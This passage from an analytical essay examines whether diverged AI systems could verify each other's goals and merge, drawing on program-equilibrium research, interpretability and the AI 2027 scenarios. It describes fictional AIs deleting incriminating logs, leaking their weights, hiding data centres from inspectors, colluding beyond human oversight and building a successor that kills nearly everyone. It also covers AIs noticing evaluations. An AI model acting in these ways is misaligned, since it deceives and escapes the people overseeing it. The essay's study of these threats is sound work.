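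DiGiovanni worries that early AIs or their developers could make crude commitments that rule out all of these methods before anyone has studied them properly. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case. The Center also plans to test whether current models recommend commitments of this kind. It has found the models mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, even with a lot of explanation.

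## Whether AIs can show each other their true goals

Most remedies for failed bargaining require the AIs to verify something about each other, and what they need to verify depends on the deal. Under a treaty or a trade, the data-centre AI mainly needs to know what the drug-research AI will do, such as whether it will hand over the power stations it promised. To negotiate shares, it also needs to know how strong the drug-research AI is, because that affects what each would get from a war. Before a merger, it needs to know what the drug-research AI wants, because half of the successor's goal may come from the drug-research AI's goal.

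An AI could reveal its resources, its goals or its future conduct without revealing the others. Inspectors could count its chips and learn nothing about its goals. The AI could put a simple program in charge of a site, making what happens there predictable without revealing its goals. Knowing an AI's goal isn't enough to predict what it will do, as Soares's example of the locked-up paperclip AI shows. Most of the theory is about predicting conduct, so it helps AIs that want a treaty more directly than AIs that want to merge.

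### Programs that read each other's code

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each left to spend. Both value a dollar spent fighting climate change at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3 units and doesn't care about the other's town. If both give to the climate, each gets 2 × 20,000 = 40,000 units. If both give locally, each gets 30,000. If only one gives locally, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000.

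Each fund gets 10,000 more by giving locally, whatever the other does, so both give locally and end up with less than they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The funds are spending their last money, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

Now suppose each fund leaves the decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. One possible program gives to the climate if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise gives locally. If both funds submit this program, both give to the climate. A fund that switched to any other program would make its counterpart give locally and would get at most 30,000 instead of 40,000, so neither fund has a reason to switch. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of stable pair a program equilibrium.

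The identical-code program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Two researchers described the program in the 1980s, one in the programming language BASIC and the other as a mathematical formula, and those two versions would have defected against each other.

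### Cooperation by proof

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical. One of them, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

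When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that they cooperate. Under the theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement itself.

If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would have a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and the statement would be true. This conditional can itself be proved from the two programs. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. The argument depends on what the programs do, not on how they are written, so it also works for FairBots in different programming languages.

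FairBot also cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway, which costs a fund 10,000 units. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simpler program that needs no proofs. It cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the choice of the program it simulates.

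| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-code program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulating program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 99% of the time |

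These programs are hard to use in practice. LaVictoire and colleagues assume unlimited computing power, although a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to some length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study these limited programs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, but the search would still take too long to run, so they proved what the programs would do. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs could read each other's code. They analysed it so poorly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

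### Near-copies and drift

Two copies of one AI might cooperate without proving their goals to each other. An AI facing an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma can reason that the copy will choose whatever it chooses, so it should cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that decision theorists disagree about this. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because an AI that cooperates can expect its copy to do the same. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. People rarely face this problem, but AIs could, because developers routinely copy software.

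Drift weakens each of these ways to cooperate. The identical-code program fails as soon as fine-tuning changes a single parameter. The argument from similar reasoning weakens gradually as the AIs become less sure that they would reach the same conclusion. Proof-based programs don't need to be alike, but nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network will cooperate.

Diverged AIs would still know something about each other, such as which ancestor they share. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this partial knowledge with eight programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each program received a clue about which of the eight it was facing, and cooperated if, given the clue, it was at least 80% sure of facing a program it would want to cooperate with. When clues based on the programs' behaviour removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other program, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%,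 an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

More trusting programs needed less information. Those that required only 50% confidence could sustain full cooperation once the clues removed 14% of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty needed to know exactly which program they faced. If real AIs behaved at all like this, a slowly diverging lineage might cooperate fully for a long time and then suddenly stop.

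Duclaux and colleagues also prove that information about the players' programs is useless if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other sees. The stable outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, so both defect. Shared ancestry seems to be information of this kind, because a descendant whose goals have changed still has the same ancestor. An AI that trusted it only because of their shared ancestry would have no way to notice the change.

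### Language models as players

Language models can read code that a proof search couldn't handle. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked models to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with gibberish. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

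Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten rounds of rewriting, and before each rewrite an agent could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote programs designed to mislead a reader, but did not score much better than their opponents.

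The researchers used these scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, honest and deceptive populations were both stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score replaced both types. So readable code made honest cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. After the first round, the programs also relied little on each other's code and responded to past behaviour instead.

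The nine strategies in Glass were short documents in plain English instead of code. They played a game in which one side has 60 units and either splits them evenly or keeps everything. For each of the 81 pairings, Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the first strategy implied. The strategy "share with anyone who would share with me" came first with 59.1 points. Always sharing earned 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4.

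When two copies of the winning strategy meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with its text, much as with two FairBots. The judge chose sharing. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the judge's decisions in 97.5% and 96.3% of pairings, so capable models seem to read such documents similarly. A misreading could still cause a large loss, because each extra unit of money was worth less than the last, and so receiving half the money was worth about five times what the other side lost by giving it up.

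In both experiments, the code or document controlled what happened in the game. Players could write something misleading, but they could not submit one strategy and play another. The experiments are therefore evidence that AIs could predict each other's conduct if they let readable code or documents make their decisions. They provide little evidence about whether one AI can discover another's goals, because nobody had to look inside a model to predict what it would do.

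### Reading a neural network

Sceptics object that an AI built as a neural network has no readable source code. Its parameters are available, but studying them is more like looking at a person's brain scan than reading a program, and people don't settle conflicts by exchanging brain scans. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that program equilibrium faces problems when one party cannot inspect all of the other's code, or when the other can change it afterwards.

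The comparison with brain scans is somewhat too pessimistic. Researchers can read every number in a network exactly, run copies of it on any input, and change one part to see what happens. These advantages have helped interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, make real progress. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and has found a kind of mental workspace in Claude with thoughts that never appear in its answers.

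However, reading some of a model's thoughts falls far short of a full account of its goals. Anthropic says its techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning, which is a more modest achievement. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how one research team turned to testable tasks that bear on safety problems in today's models.

A tool that is right most of the time is useful to a developer that has other safeguards and can retrain a model if something goes wrong, but an AI about to give up everything it owns has neither. The AI would also need to know what the other model would want in situations that model has never faced, which current tools aren't designed to show. A translated thought reveals only what a model is considering at one moment.

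Members of one lineage may again find it easier, at first, to show each other their goals. Networks that share their early training tend to keep the same arrangement of parts, as Frankle and colleagues found with image models, so a tool made for inspecting the ancestor might work on its descendants for a while. It would probably become less accurate as they drifted, and might fail first on whatever had changed most.

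Instead of reading a rival's network, an AI could test the rival by running a copy of it through many situations. But models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, sometimes said so during Anthropic's safety evaluations, and the talk on pragmatic interpretability uses Anthropic's study of the problem as one of its main examples. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem to their proof about useless information. Testing can deter bad conduct only if an AI cannot tell the tests from the real interaction. The moment when a rival hands over all its resources would be especially hard to fake in a test, because it happens only once.

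None of this rules out much better tools. The AIs in Dai's argument would be far more capable than today's researchers, and might understand networks in ways that people do not. But they would be trying to understand minds as capable as their own, which might also have grown more complicated.

### Reasons to stay opaque

Even an AI that could make itself fully readable might not want to. Douglas Reay (2018), in *Believable Promises*, gives the example of a government that asks construction companies for sealed bids and hires the cheapest. The ideal bid is one dollar below the competitor's, so a company that could predict its competitor's bid exactly would have an immense advantage. Reay argues that, for the same reason, competing AIs won't reveal enough about their code and values for others to emulate them.

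Being predictable helps in the prisoner's dilemma because each program's choice depends on what the other will do. A sealed bid doesn't depend on what the competitor will do, so a competitor who can predict it can exploit it without giving anything in return. An AI would therefore want others to be able to predict its promises but not the lowest offer it would accept. In the earlier example with 100 chips, B would accept anything above 30. If A learned this and could commit itself to a demand, it could take nearly all of the 20 chips' worth that the two save by not fighting.

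An AI that opened its network to prove that it keeps promises might also reveal how little it would settle for or where its defences are weak. If these all depend on the same parameters, it may be impossible to reveal one without the others. Reay worries that a rival could spy on a supposedly neutral program while it examines an AI, and would therefore spread the inspection over many computers whose locations are hard to find.

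Reay still thinks that believable promises between AIs are possible, because they don't require complete proof. An AI can discount a promise according to how much it doubts the other side, and accept the deal if enough value remains. That works well for a small trade. In a merger, an AI risks everything it has on its judgment of the other side, so even a modest discount could make the deal worse than staying separate.

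### Revealing only to those who reveal

An AI could also make its openness depend on what the other side does. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses an example about two countries to show what this could achieve. The figures here are invented. Country A offers country B part of a territory worth 100, and B either accepts or fights. War reduces each side's payoff by 10. B is probably weak, with a 30% chance of winning, but A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is strong and would win 70% of the time.

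A weak B accepts any offer of at least 20, and a strong B any offer of at least 60. If A offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 20, its expected share is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74, so it offers 20. If B is strong, it then goes to war, and both sides suffer losses they could have avoided if A had known B's strength.

B could invite inspectors to confirm its strength. Economists have found that parties who can prove what they know often end up revealing everything. The strongest have a reason to prove their strength, which makes those who stay silent look weaker, so the next strongest prove theirs too, and so on. In this example, though, the inspectors would also discover a weak point in B's defences. A would gain 15 from a surprise attack there, and B would lose 25. Without the inspection, A would have to guess between two places, and it would lose too much from a wrong guess to risk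 attacking.

| What happens if B is strong | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B reveals nothing and fights | 20 | 60 |
| B reveals everything, receives 70, and A then attacks the weak point | 45 | 45 |
| B reveals everything on condition that A pays 70 and does not attack | 30 | 70 |

B would rather fight than reveal everything without conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that both sides act through programs that can read each other. B's program reveals B's secrets only if A's program will give B the agreed share and not exploit the weak point. A's program will do that only if B's program reveals the secrets. Compared with a war, each side gains 10.

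They prove that such programs can make any achievable outcome an equilibrium, provided that each party expects at least as much from it as it could secure if all the others tried to punish it. This includes Pareto-optimal deals that ordinary bargaining cannot reach. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, deals fail because a buyer or seller can gain by misreporting its values. Here the programs can check what a party reveals, so it cannot lie. A party that refuses to take part learns nothing, which matters because some punishments work only while it remains ignorant.

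The simplest version of the proof uses programs that recognise each other exactly, which makes them as fragile as the identical-code program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a version based on the simulating program. This program reveals its secrets and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise checks whether the other side would do both. With two players, it is very similar to the original simulating program, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). A cheat can exploit the unconditional cooperation, but if its probability is 1%, cheating gains at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

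The theorem shows that a good deal can be stable, but not that the parties will reach it. Many deals satisfy its condition, some favouring A and others B, so the parties still have to agree on one. The theorem also assumes that both start with the same probabilities for what the other might be hiding, which diverged AIs may not. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough to meet its requirements, and they present it as an ideal to work towards.

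Sharing a program may also reveal the secrets it is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing the secrets in a separate part of the system, or putting copies of both AIs in a sealed computing environment. The copies could read each other completely but report only what each side had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents. This would make it safer for an AI to be open about its goals. But if the AIs were neural networks, the copies would still have to understand each other's parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained AIs could do so unless their developers had planned for it. Descendants of one model at least start from a common design.

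## Whether AIs can bind themselves to the deal

Two AIs could know each other's goals perfectly and still go to war, because either might break an agreement as soon as doing so served its goals better than keeping it. This is the commitment problem, one of the two explanations Fearon found convincing of why rational parties fight.

In the earlier example of two countries, the problem hurts both sides, including the one that would cheat. Country A would win a war with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. If A also attacks after losing the die roll, B's risk of being conquered rises to 0.99. Suppose conquering B is worth $10 trillion to A, and independence is worth $20 trillion to B.

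| What happens | A expects ($ trillion) | B expects ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| War at once | 8 | 1 |
| Die roll, and A keeps its word | 9 | 2 |
| Die roll, and A attacks if it loses | 9.8 | 0.1 |

B can see that A would attack after losing, so B refuses to roll and they go to war. A gets 8 from the war instead of the 9 it would have got from an honest roll, so A would also gain if it could make cheating impossible.

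A large enough penalty for attacking would make A keep its word. After losing the roll, A expects to gain 0.9 × $10 trillion − $1 trillion = $8 trillion by attacking, so the penalty would have to exceed $8 trillion. A could deposit that much with a third party, but if the two AIs controlled nearly everything between them, no third party would be strong enough to hold the deposit.

Having more parties doesn't necessarily help. One commenter imagined ten superintelligences that promise never to betray each other. Nine of them destroy the one whose goals differ most, renew the promise among themselves, and later turn on the next.

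### Building a successor together

Dai's secure joint construction, described in 2009, is meant to let two AIs merge without trust or a third party. It adapts Tim Freeman's idea for how an AI could prove what program it runs. The AI would let a second AI watch the construction of a new machine running that program, then give the machine everything it owned and shut down. Dai pointed out that if the second AI also handed over its resources and shut down, the same process would merge the two.

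The full procedure has four steps:

1. One AI proposes a design for the successor, including how it will make decisions. The other makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree.
2. They build the successor together, and each checks that it really follows the agreed design.
3. Each AI transfers its resources to the successor.
4. Both original AIs shut down.

Because both AIs create the successor, they can run it in a test environment and examine its inner workings, so neither has to rely on source code that its rival could have faked. To agree on terms, however, they still need to know something about each other's goals and strength.

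### Making the handover safe

The riskiest moment comes when the successor is complete but still owns nothing. If the drug-research AI from the running example handed over its laboratories first, the data-centre AI might keep its own resources and try to seize the laboratories too.

Dai's solution was to write a rule into the successor. It pursues the joint goal only if both AIs hand over their resources. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted. The table compares this with a successor that always pursues the joint goal. The drug-research AI's utility comes first in each pair, and the figures for a one-sided handover without the rule are new.

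| Who hands over | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 82, 82 | 82, 82 |
| Only the drug-research AI | 35, 90 | 56, 44 |
| Only the data-centre AI | 90, 30 | 56, 44 |
| Neither | 56, 44 | 56, 44 |

Without the rule, each AI does better by holding back its resources, whatever the other does. The rule removes the risk of handing them over, because the successor will then fight for the AI just as the AI would have fought for itself.

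But an AI also loses nothing by holding back if it expects the other to do the same. If handing over lowered its utility by even one point, each AI would want some assurance that the other would do so too.

The rule also makes the successor harder to build. The successor must contain an accurate model of how each AI would behave alone, and each AI will want to inspect the model of the other. That inspection might reveal things the other would rather hide, such as the least it would accept. The successor must also be able to tell whether a transfer is complete, because otherwise an AI that handed over 95% of its chips and hid the rest might pass as honest.

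### Joint construction and shared source code

Dai conjectured that secure joint construction allows exactly the same cooperation as shared source code, which program equilibrium assumes. Dai reasoned that if AIs could read each other's code, they would probably all rewrite themselves to use the same decision procedure, which would in effect make them a single machine spread over several places. One commenter objected that AIs far apart might find it hard or infeasible to merge, because signals cannot travel faster than light. Dai agreed, but had already allowed for a successor spread over many sites, which would have extra problems to solve, such as recognising which machines are part of it.

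The LessWrong writer cousin_it found the proposal too vague and asked for a version simple enough to program. Dai replied with a game that includes a construction service. Each player sends the service a program, and the service builds one machine for each different program it receives. Players then choose whether to let their machine act for them.

Conitzer and Oesterheld's two charitable funds could use such a service. Each would submit the same program, which gives to the climate if both funds have handed over control and gives locally otherwise. If both hand over control, each gets 40,000 units, but a fund that holds back gets at most 30,000 because the machine then gives the other fund's money locally. The two programs must match exactly. That requirement made the identical-code program fragile, but it matters less here because the funds can agree on the text before they submit it.

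Another reader formalized the conjecture as two games. In the merger game, each player names a joint plan and a fallback. If the plans match, the players carry out that plan. Otherwise, each plays its fallback. In the source-code game, each player submits a program that reads the others' programs before choosing.

At first the source-code game seemed to allow more than the merger game. Suppose the paperclip and staple AIs want a lottery with 60–40 odds. Each can submit the same program with a random digit attached. The programs add the two digits and keep the last digit of the total, making paperclips for 0 to 5 and staples for 6 to 9. If either AI picks its digit at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. The merger game had no equivalent until the reader allowed players to name either a single joint plan or a lottery over joint plans.

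A further comment gave a proof that, with that change, the two games have the same stable outcomes. These are all the lotteries that give each player, on average, at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. The conjecture therefore holds in this model. Like DiGiovanni and Clifton's later theorem, the result shows which deals can last but not which one the AIs would choose. It also assumes that the construction service works and that nobody can submit one program and run another, conditions that two AIs would have to meet in the physical world.

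### Replacing two AIs chip by chip

Fiction has explored the physical side in more detail than theory has. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an arms race between the United States and China in which both governments rely on superintelligent AIs. In one of its two endings, the governments agree in 2029 to replace both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which they believe will want both countries to flourish. The two AIs design it and its hardware together. International monitors watch the United States replace its old AI on all of its chips, and China does the same.

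The AIs build Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between their own goals. The monitors confirm the replacement, but they cannot determine the new AI's goals. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why they think such a deal between the AIs could hold. The deal requires giving the successor the agreed goal, which they consider impossible today but easy once someone has solved alignment for superintelligence, since a developer that can align an AI to a company's specification could also align it to a treaty. It also requires making sure that both sides really carry out the replacement, which they expect to remain tricky.

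If a side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, the new AIs already running on 30% of its infrastructure will resist it, because they are loyal to the treaty. The defecting side must then fight them as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure.

The table shows this for two sides that have equal numbers of chips and replace them at the same pace, assuming that strength depends only on the number of chips. The third column accounts for the possibility that the defector cuts the power to the successor's chips in its own territory. The last column shows what happens if the defector has secretly made the successor loyal to itself.

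| Chips replaced so far | Defector's share of active chips | If it shuts off the successor's chips on its side | If the successor secretly serves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 47% | 55% |
| 30% | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 75% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% | 95% |

If the successor is loyal to the treaty, a side that wants to defect should defect at the start, when it can expect no more than it would have got from fighting without a deal. Each chip it replaces makes defection less attractive. A side that replaces its chips faster than its rival doesn't risk much either, because the successor would still use the new chips to fight a defector. This applies the idea behind Dai's safe-transfer rule gradually.

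If the successor is compromised, gradual replacement works against the honest side. The more that side hands over, the weaker it becomes, and it may not discover the tampering until the replacement is nearly complete. Gradual replacement therefore protects well against a partner that openly backs out, but only a little against one that tampered with the successor's design.

### Hidden copies

A side could also keep the agreement in public while hiding a data centre that runs its old AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that this would be easy. But once the successor runs on most of a country's infrastructure, it has to search for and expose hidden data centres, including that country's own. They conclude that secret violations would be extremely risky.

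AIs can probably hide more easily than people. One reader of Dai's 2019 post on coordination argued that human bodies make promises easier to enforce, because people have trouble hiding from a government. Software that can copy itself anywhere might break an agreement more safely. The final step of Dai's procedure, in which the original AIs shut down, is especially hard to check, because a neural network's parameters are a file and nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone.

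In an extreme case from AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Agent-4 has leaked its parameters onto public websites and underground forums before the deal, and more than a dozen governments run it. The AIs therefore plan to control the chips instead of the parameters. They want most of the world's AI chips to be new ones that can run only Consensus-1, so that old copies would have few chips to run on.

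The AIs estimate that making enough of these chips will take nearly a year. Until then, governments rely on cruder measures that inspectors can easily check. They shut down roughly 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining processors so that nobody can train AIs on them. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared chips below 5% of the world total. The economy suffers badly, and the treaty could collapse at any time.

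Five percent of the chips would be too few to win an open fight, but might be enough for research. The declared chips would have 19 times as much computing power as the hidden ones. If the owner of the hidden chips doubled the work it got from each one every three months, while everyone else obeyed the ban on AI development, it would catch up in about 13 months, only slightly longer than it takes to make the new chips. A slower rate of improvement would leave more time to find the hidden site, so the danger depends heavily on how fast AI can improve with little hardware.

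Inspectors in the story also search data centres for Agent-4's "fingerprint", a pattern that identifies the model. AI Futures Project is very uncertain whether such a method would work against an AI trying to evade it. The search might be harder still within one lineage, because further training could change a model's fingerprint and a permitted relative might look much like the forbidden original.

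### Faked evidence

Some of the evidence AIs would use to check each other comes from the AIs themselves. In the same scenario, the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other and gives each the other's memory and activity logs. Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating entries from its logs, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's record. After a week of testing, Elara-3 is increasingly sure that Agent-4 is hostile, but human scientists find the results ambiguous.

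AI Futures Project thinks an honest AI has an advantage because lies eventually contradict something. In the story, this advantage helps Elara-3 more than it helps the humans. That supports the idea, which Yudkowsky and Soares also argue for, that AIs could make deals with each other that people could not safely join. However, the story is fiction, and Agent-4 could have been written as a slightly better liar.

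Lack of access is another obstacle. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, an American AI suspects that its Chinese counterpart is only pretending to be aligned. US diplomats say they can prove this if allowed to examine the Chinese AI's parameters, but China's leaders suspect a trick and refuse. Earlier in the same ending, the two governments consider several ways to verify an agreement but don't reach one, because neither is convinced that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty.

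Joint construction reduces the need for such evidence, but even open code can hide malicious behavior. Programmers have held contests to write code that looks innocent but does something malicious. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, could insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source code. Two AIs would therefore have to check the successor's design, their tools, and whatever they had used to make those tools.

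The usual reply is that software proofs can rule out many of these tricks. Engineers have already proved that one small operating-system kernel and one compiler behave as specified. If the successor were an ordinary program, two superintelligences might well be able to prove everything they needed. But if it were a neural network, proving that a computer runs it correctly would not show what it will do in a new situation.

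### A successor that goes wrong

Even if neither side cheats, the successor they build might not pursue the agreed goal. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs are fairly but not entirely certain that their successor, Consensus-1, will honour their secret division of the universe. By the time Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's chips, they can do little except wait.

How reliable a successor must be depends on the alternative to merging. In the running example, suppose a successful successor would be worth 82 to each AI and a failed one 20, the same as losing a war. If the chance of success is p, the merger is worth 82p + 20(1 − p) to each AI. The last row of the table assumes the two AIs could trade with only small losses.

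| Alternative to merging | Value to drug-research AI | Value to data-centre AI | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 56 | 44 | 58% and 39% |
| Even division without trade | 70 | 70 | 81% for both |
| Even division with trade | 78 | 78 | 94% for both |

Desperate AIs might therefore accept a successor they only half trust, but AIs that can already trade in peace should wait for one they trust much more. Dai's claim that merging will replace trade depends on meeting this higher standard, while Alexander's argument that merging is better than war depends only on meeting the lower one.

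A planted back door may be impossible to tell from an honest mistake. If the successor seemed to favour data centres slightly, the drug-research AI could not be sure whether its partner had caused this on purpose.

The 2026 version of Consensus-1 also differs from Dai's successor because the original AIs continue to exist and keep their own goals, so they don't have to settle on one. AI Futures Project compares Consensus-1 to a government that people submit to so that their neighbours can't rob them. If it failed, the three AIs would be rivals again.

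### Who guards the building site

Two AIs that build a successor together seem to need some security before the successor exists to provide it. If the construction site is in territory that the data-centre AI controls, that AI could seize the site or secretly replace a part of the successor. AIs that cannot trust each other to keep a treaty might not trust each other to build the successor honestly either.

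Secret tampering with the successor is more dangerous than seizure. The successor owns very little until the AIs transfer their resources, so an AI that seized it before then would gain little, and its rival would hand over nothing. Tampering, however, goes unnoticed until the transfer has begun. Each AI could inspect everything at the site, or they could build two successors on separate sites and compare them, but neither method would reveal a flaw in a part that both sides had accepted.

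In a discussion of merging, one participant suggested transferring resources gradually at a site both sides monitor, with each step arranged so that any departure from the plan helps the other side. Another said that almost every deal in their business experience had involved some cheating, always in a new form. By that reasoning, an AI that could see no way for its partner to cheat should be worried. Defenders of merging answer that superintelligences could design a far more secure process than people can. That may be true, but they have not described the process, and the AI looking for a way to cheat would also be superintelligent.

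A weaker side that was growing quickly could also cheat by stalling, raising objections at every inspection until it was strong enough to demand better terms or win a war. AI Futures Project treats such shifts in power as the main reason its AIs need a lasting commitment. Elara-3 might become far more capable than its rivals, or they might build weapons it could not stop.

AIs can sometimes cooperate without any special device if they need each other. Earlier in that scenario, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI Deep-1 combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation and spread copies of both throughout a Chinese company's work. Neither can seize power alone, so neither gains by betraying the other. This could be a practical first step for AIs that don't yet trust each other enough to merge, but it works only as long as they need each other.

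### What exists today

Parts of this machinery already exist, mostly for much smaller deals. Some processors can report what software they run. The chip computes a hash, a short code derived from the software, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A customer renting a remote computer can then compare the signed hash with the expected one. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support this check.

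Comparing parameter hashes suits a jointly built successor better than diverged AIs. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so two members of a lineage that have trained separately would have different hashes, and no one could infer anything about their goals from the difference. But if two AIs had agreed on every parameter of their successor, matching hashes could confirm that each chip had loaded the agreed version.

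The check is only as secure as the chip's secret key. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys from commercial processors, in some cases by attaching equipment to the machine. A cloud customer may be able to trust a reputable company not to do that, but an AI dealing with a rival would have to assume that the rival would try it on every machine it owned. Both sides would also have to trust the manufacturer.

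Checks on how people use large numbers of chips are less mature. Proposals for an international halt to AI development call for tracking chips from the factory, gathering them in registered data centres, and inspecting those sites continuously. In AI Futures Project's story, methods for verifying that nobody is training an AI are still not ready for worldwide use at the end of 2027, and they work later only because people had already invested in them.

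Cryptographic commitment devices have had the toughest practical tests. On a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together, people can deposit money in a program that pays out under rules neither party can change afterwards. Sun, Crapis and colleagues point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that such devices already coordinate automated agents against opponents who stand to gain millions or even billions of dollars. Few experiments on cooperation between AIs have put participants under comparable pressure.

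Sun and colleagues also report weaknesses that could affect deals between AIs. Commitment devices may expose private information or fail to work as promised, and users or intermediaries may manipulate them. Many of their examples involve maximal extractable value, the profit that someone can make by choosing which transactions to include and in what order. For instance, an operator who sees a large purchase coming can buy first, then sell after the purchase raises the price. Operators may be able to take money from users this way even when the program follows its rules perfectly. Sun and colleagues want researchers to test whether methods for cooperative AI still work under attacks like these.

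In the die example, a blockchain program could securely hold country A's digital deposit in place of a trusted bank, but it couldn't physically stop an army or take back a laboratory. A would also have to lock up more than $8 trillion, the deposit would have to keep its value through a war, and the program would need a reliable report of whether A had attacked.

*Agenda*, a proposal for trade between people and misaligned AIs, suggests combining several imperfect tools. In one example, an AI with a 20% chance of taking over the world offers not to try in return for a fifth of the resources. To agree on terms, the AI may have to reveal its plans, and its developers may have to reveal their defences. Each side would therefore send an AI delegate into a sealed "negotiation box". The delegates would publish only their conclusion, and the box and their memories would then be destroyed. The terms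 would still reveal something about each side's strength.

The AI would also have to believe that the box was not a trap to make it confess. The proposal recommends that developers publicly promise never to use a fake box and keep that promise for years, so that later models learn of it in training. It adds escrow, digital signatures and a record of honoured agreements, but treats none of these as sufficient alone when the stakes are highest.

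Concern for its reputation deters a party from cheating only while it would lose more in future deals than it would gain now. This could not protect a merger, because neither side expects to deal with the other again afterward. A few copies of an AI might also lack the authority to commit the rest of their lineage, just as no single company can make commitments on behalf of humanity (*Agenda*).

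## Whether merging would make a diverged population one again

Suppose a hundred members of one lineage got past all these obstacles and merged. How far this would make them one population again depends on what "one" means. A population acts as one if its members carry out a single plan and no outsider can turn them against each other. It has one goal if all its members would rank any two outcomes the same way. It has the original goal if that ranking is also their common ancestor's.

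A population can be one in only some of these senses. Wartime allies act together while wanting different things. The teams of Claude agents that missed many sepsis cases shared a goal but still acted badly as a group. A hundred AIs could all share a goal that their ancestor would have rejected.

### How far a shared goal helps AIs act as one

*What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that a company staffed by millions of AI copies would look from the outside like "a unified intelligence", because an idea could reach every copy at once with no loss of detail.

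In the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai explains why sharing a goal would help. A monopolist would like to charge each buyer a penny less than the most that buyer would pay, since every worthwhile sale would then go through. But buyers won't reveal their maximum, so the monopolist sets one price for everyone and loses some sales. Two copies with the same goal have no reason to hide such information from each other.

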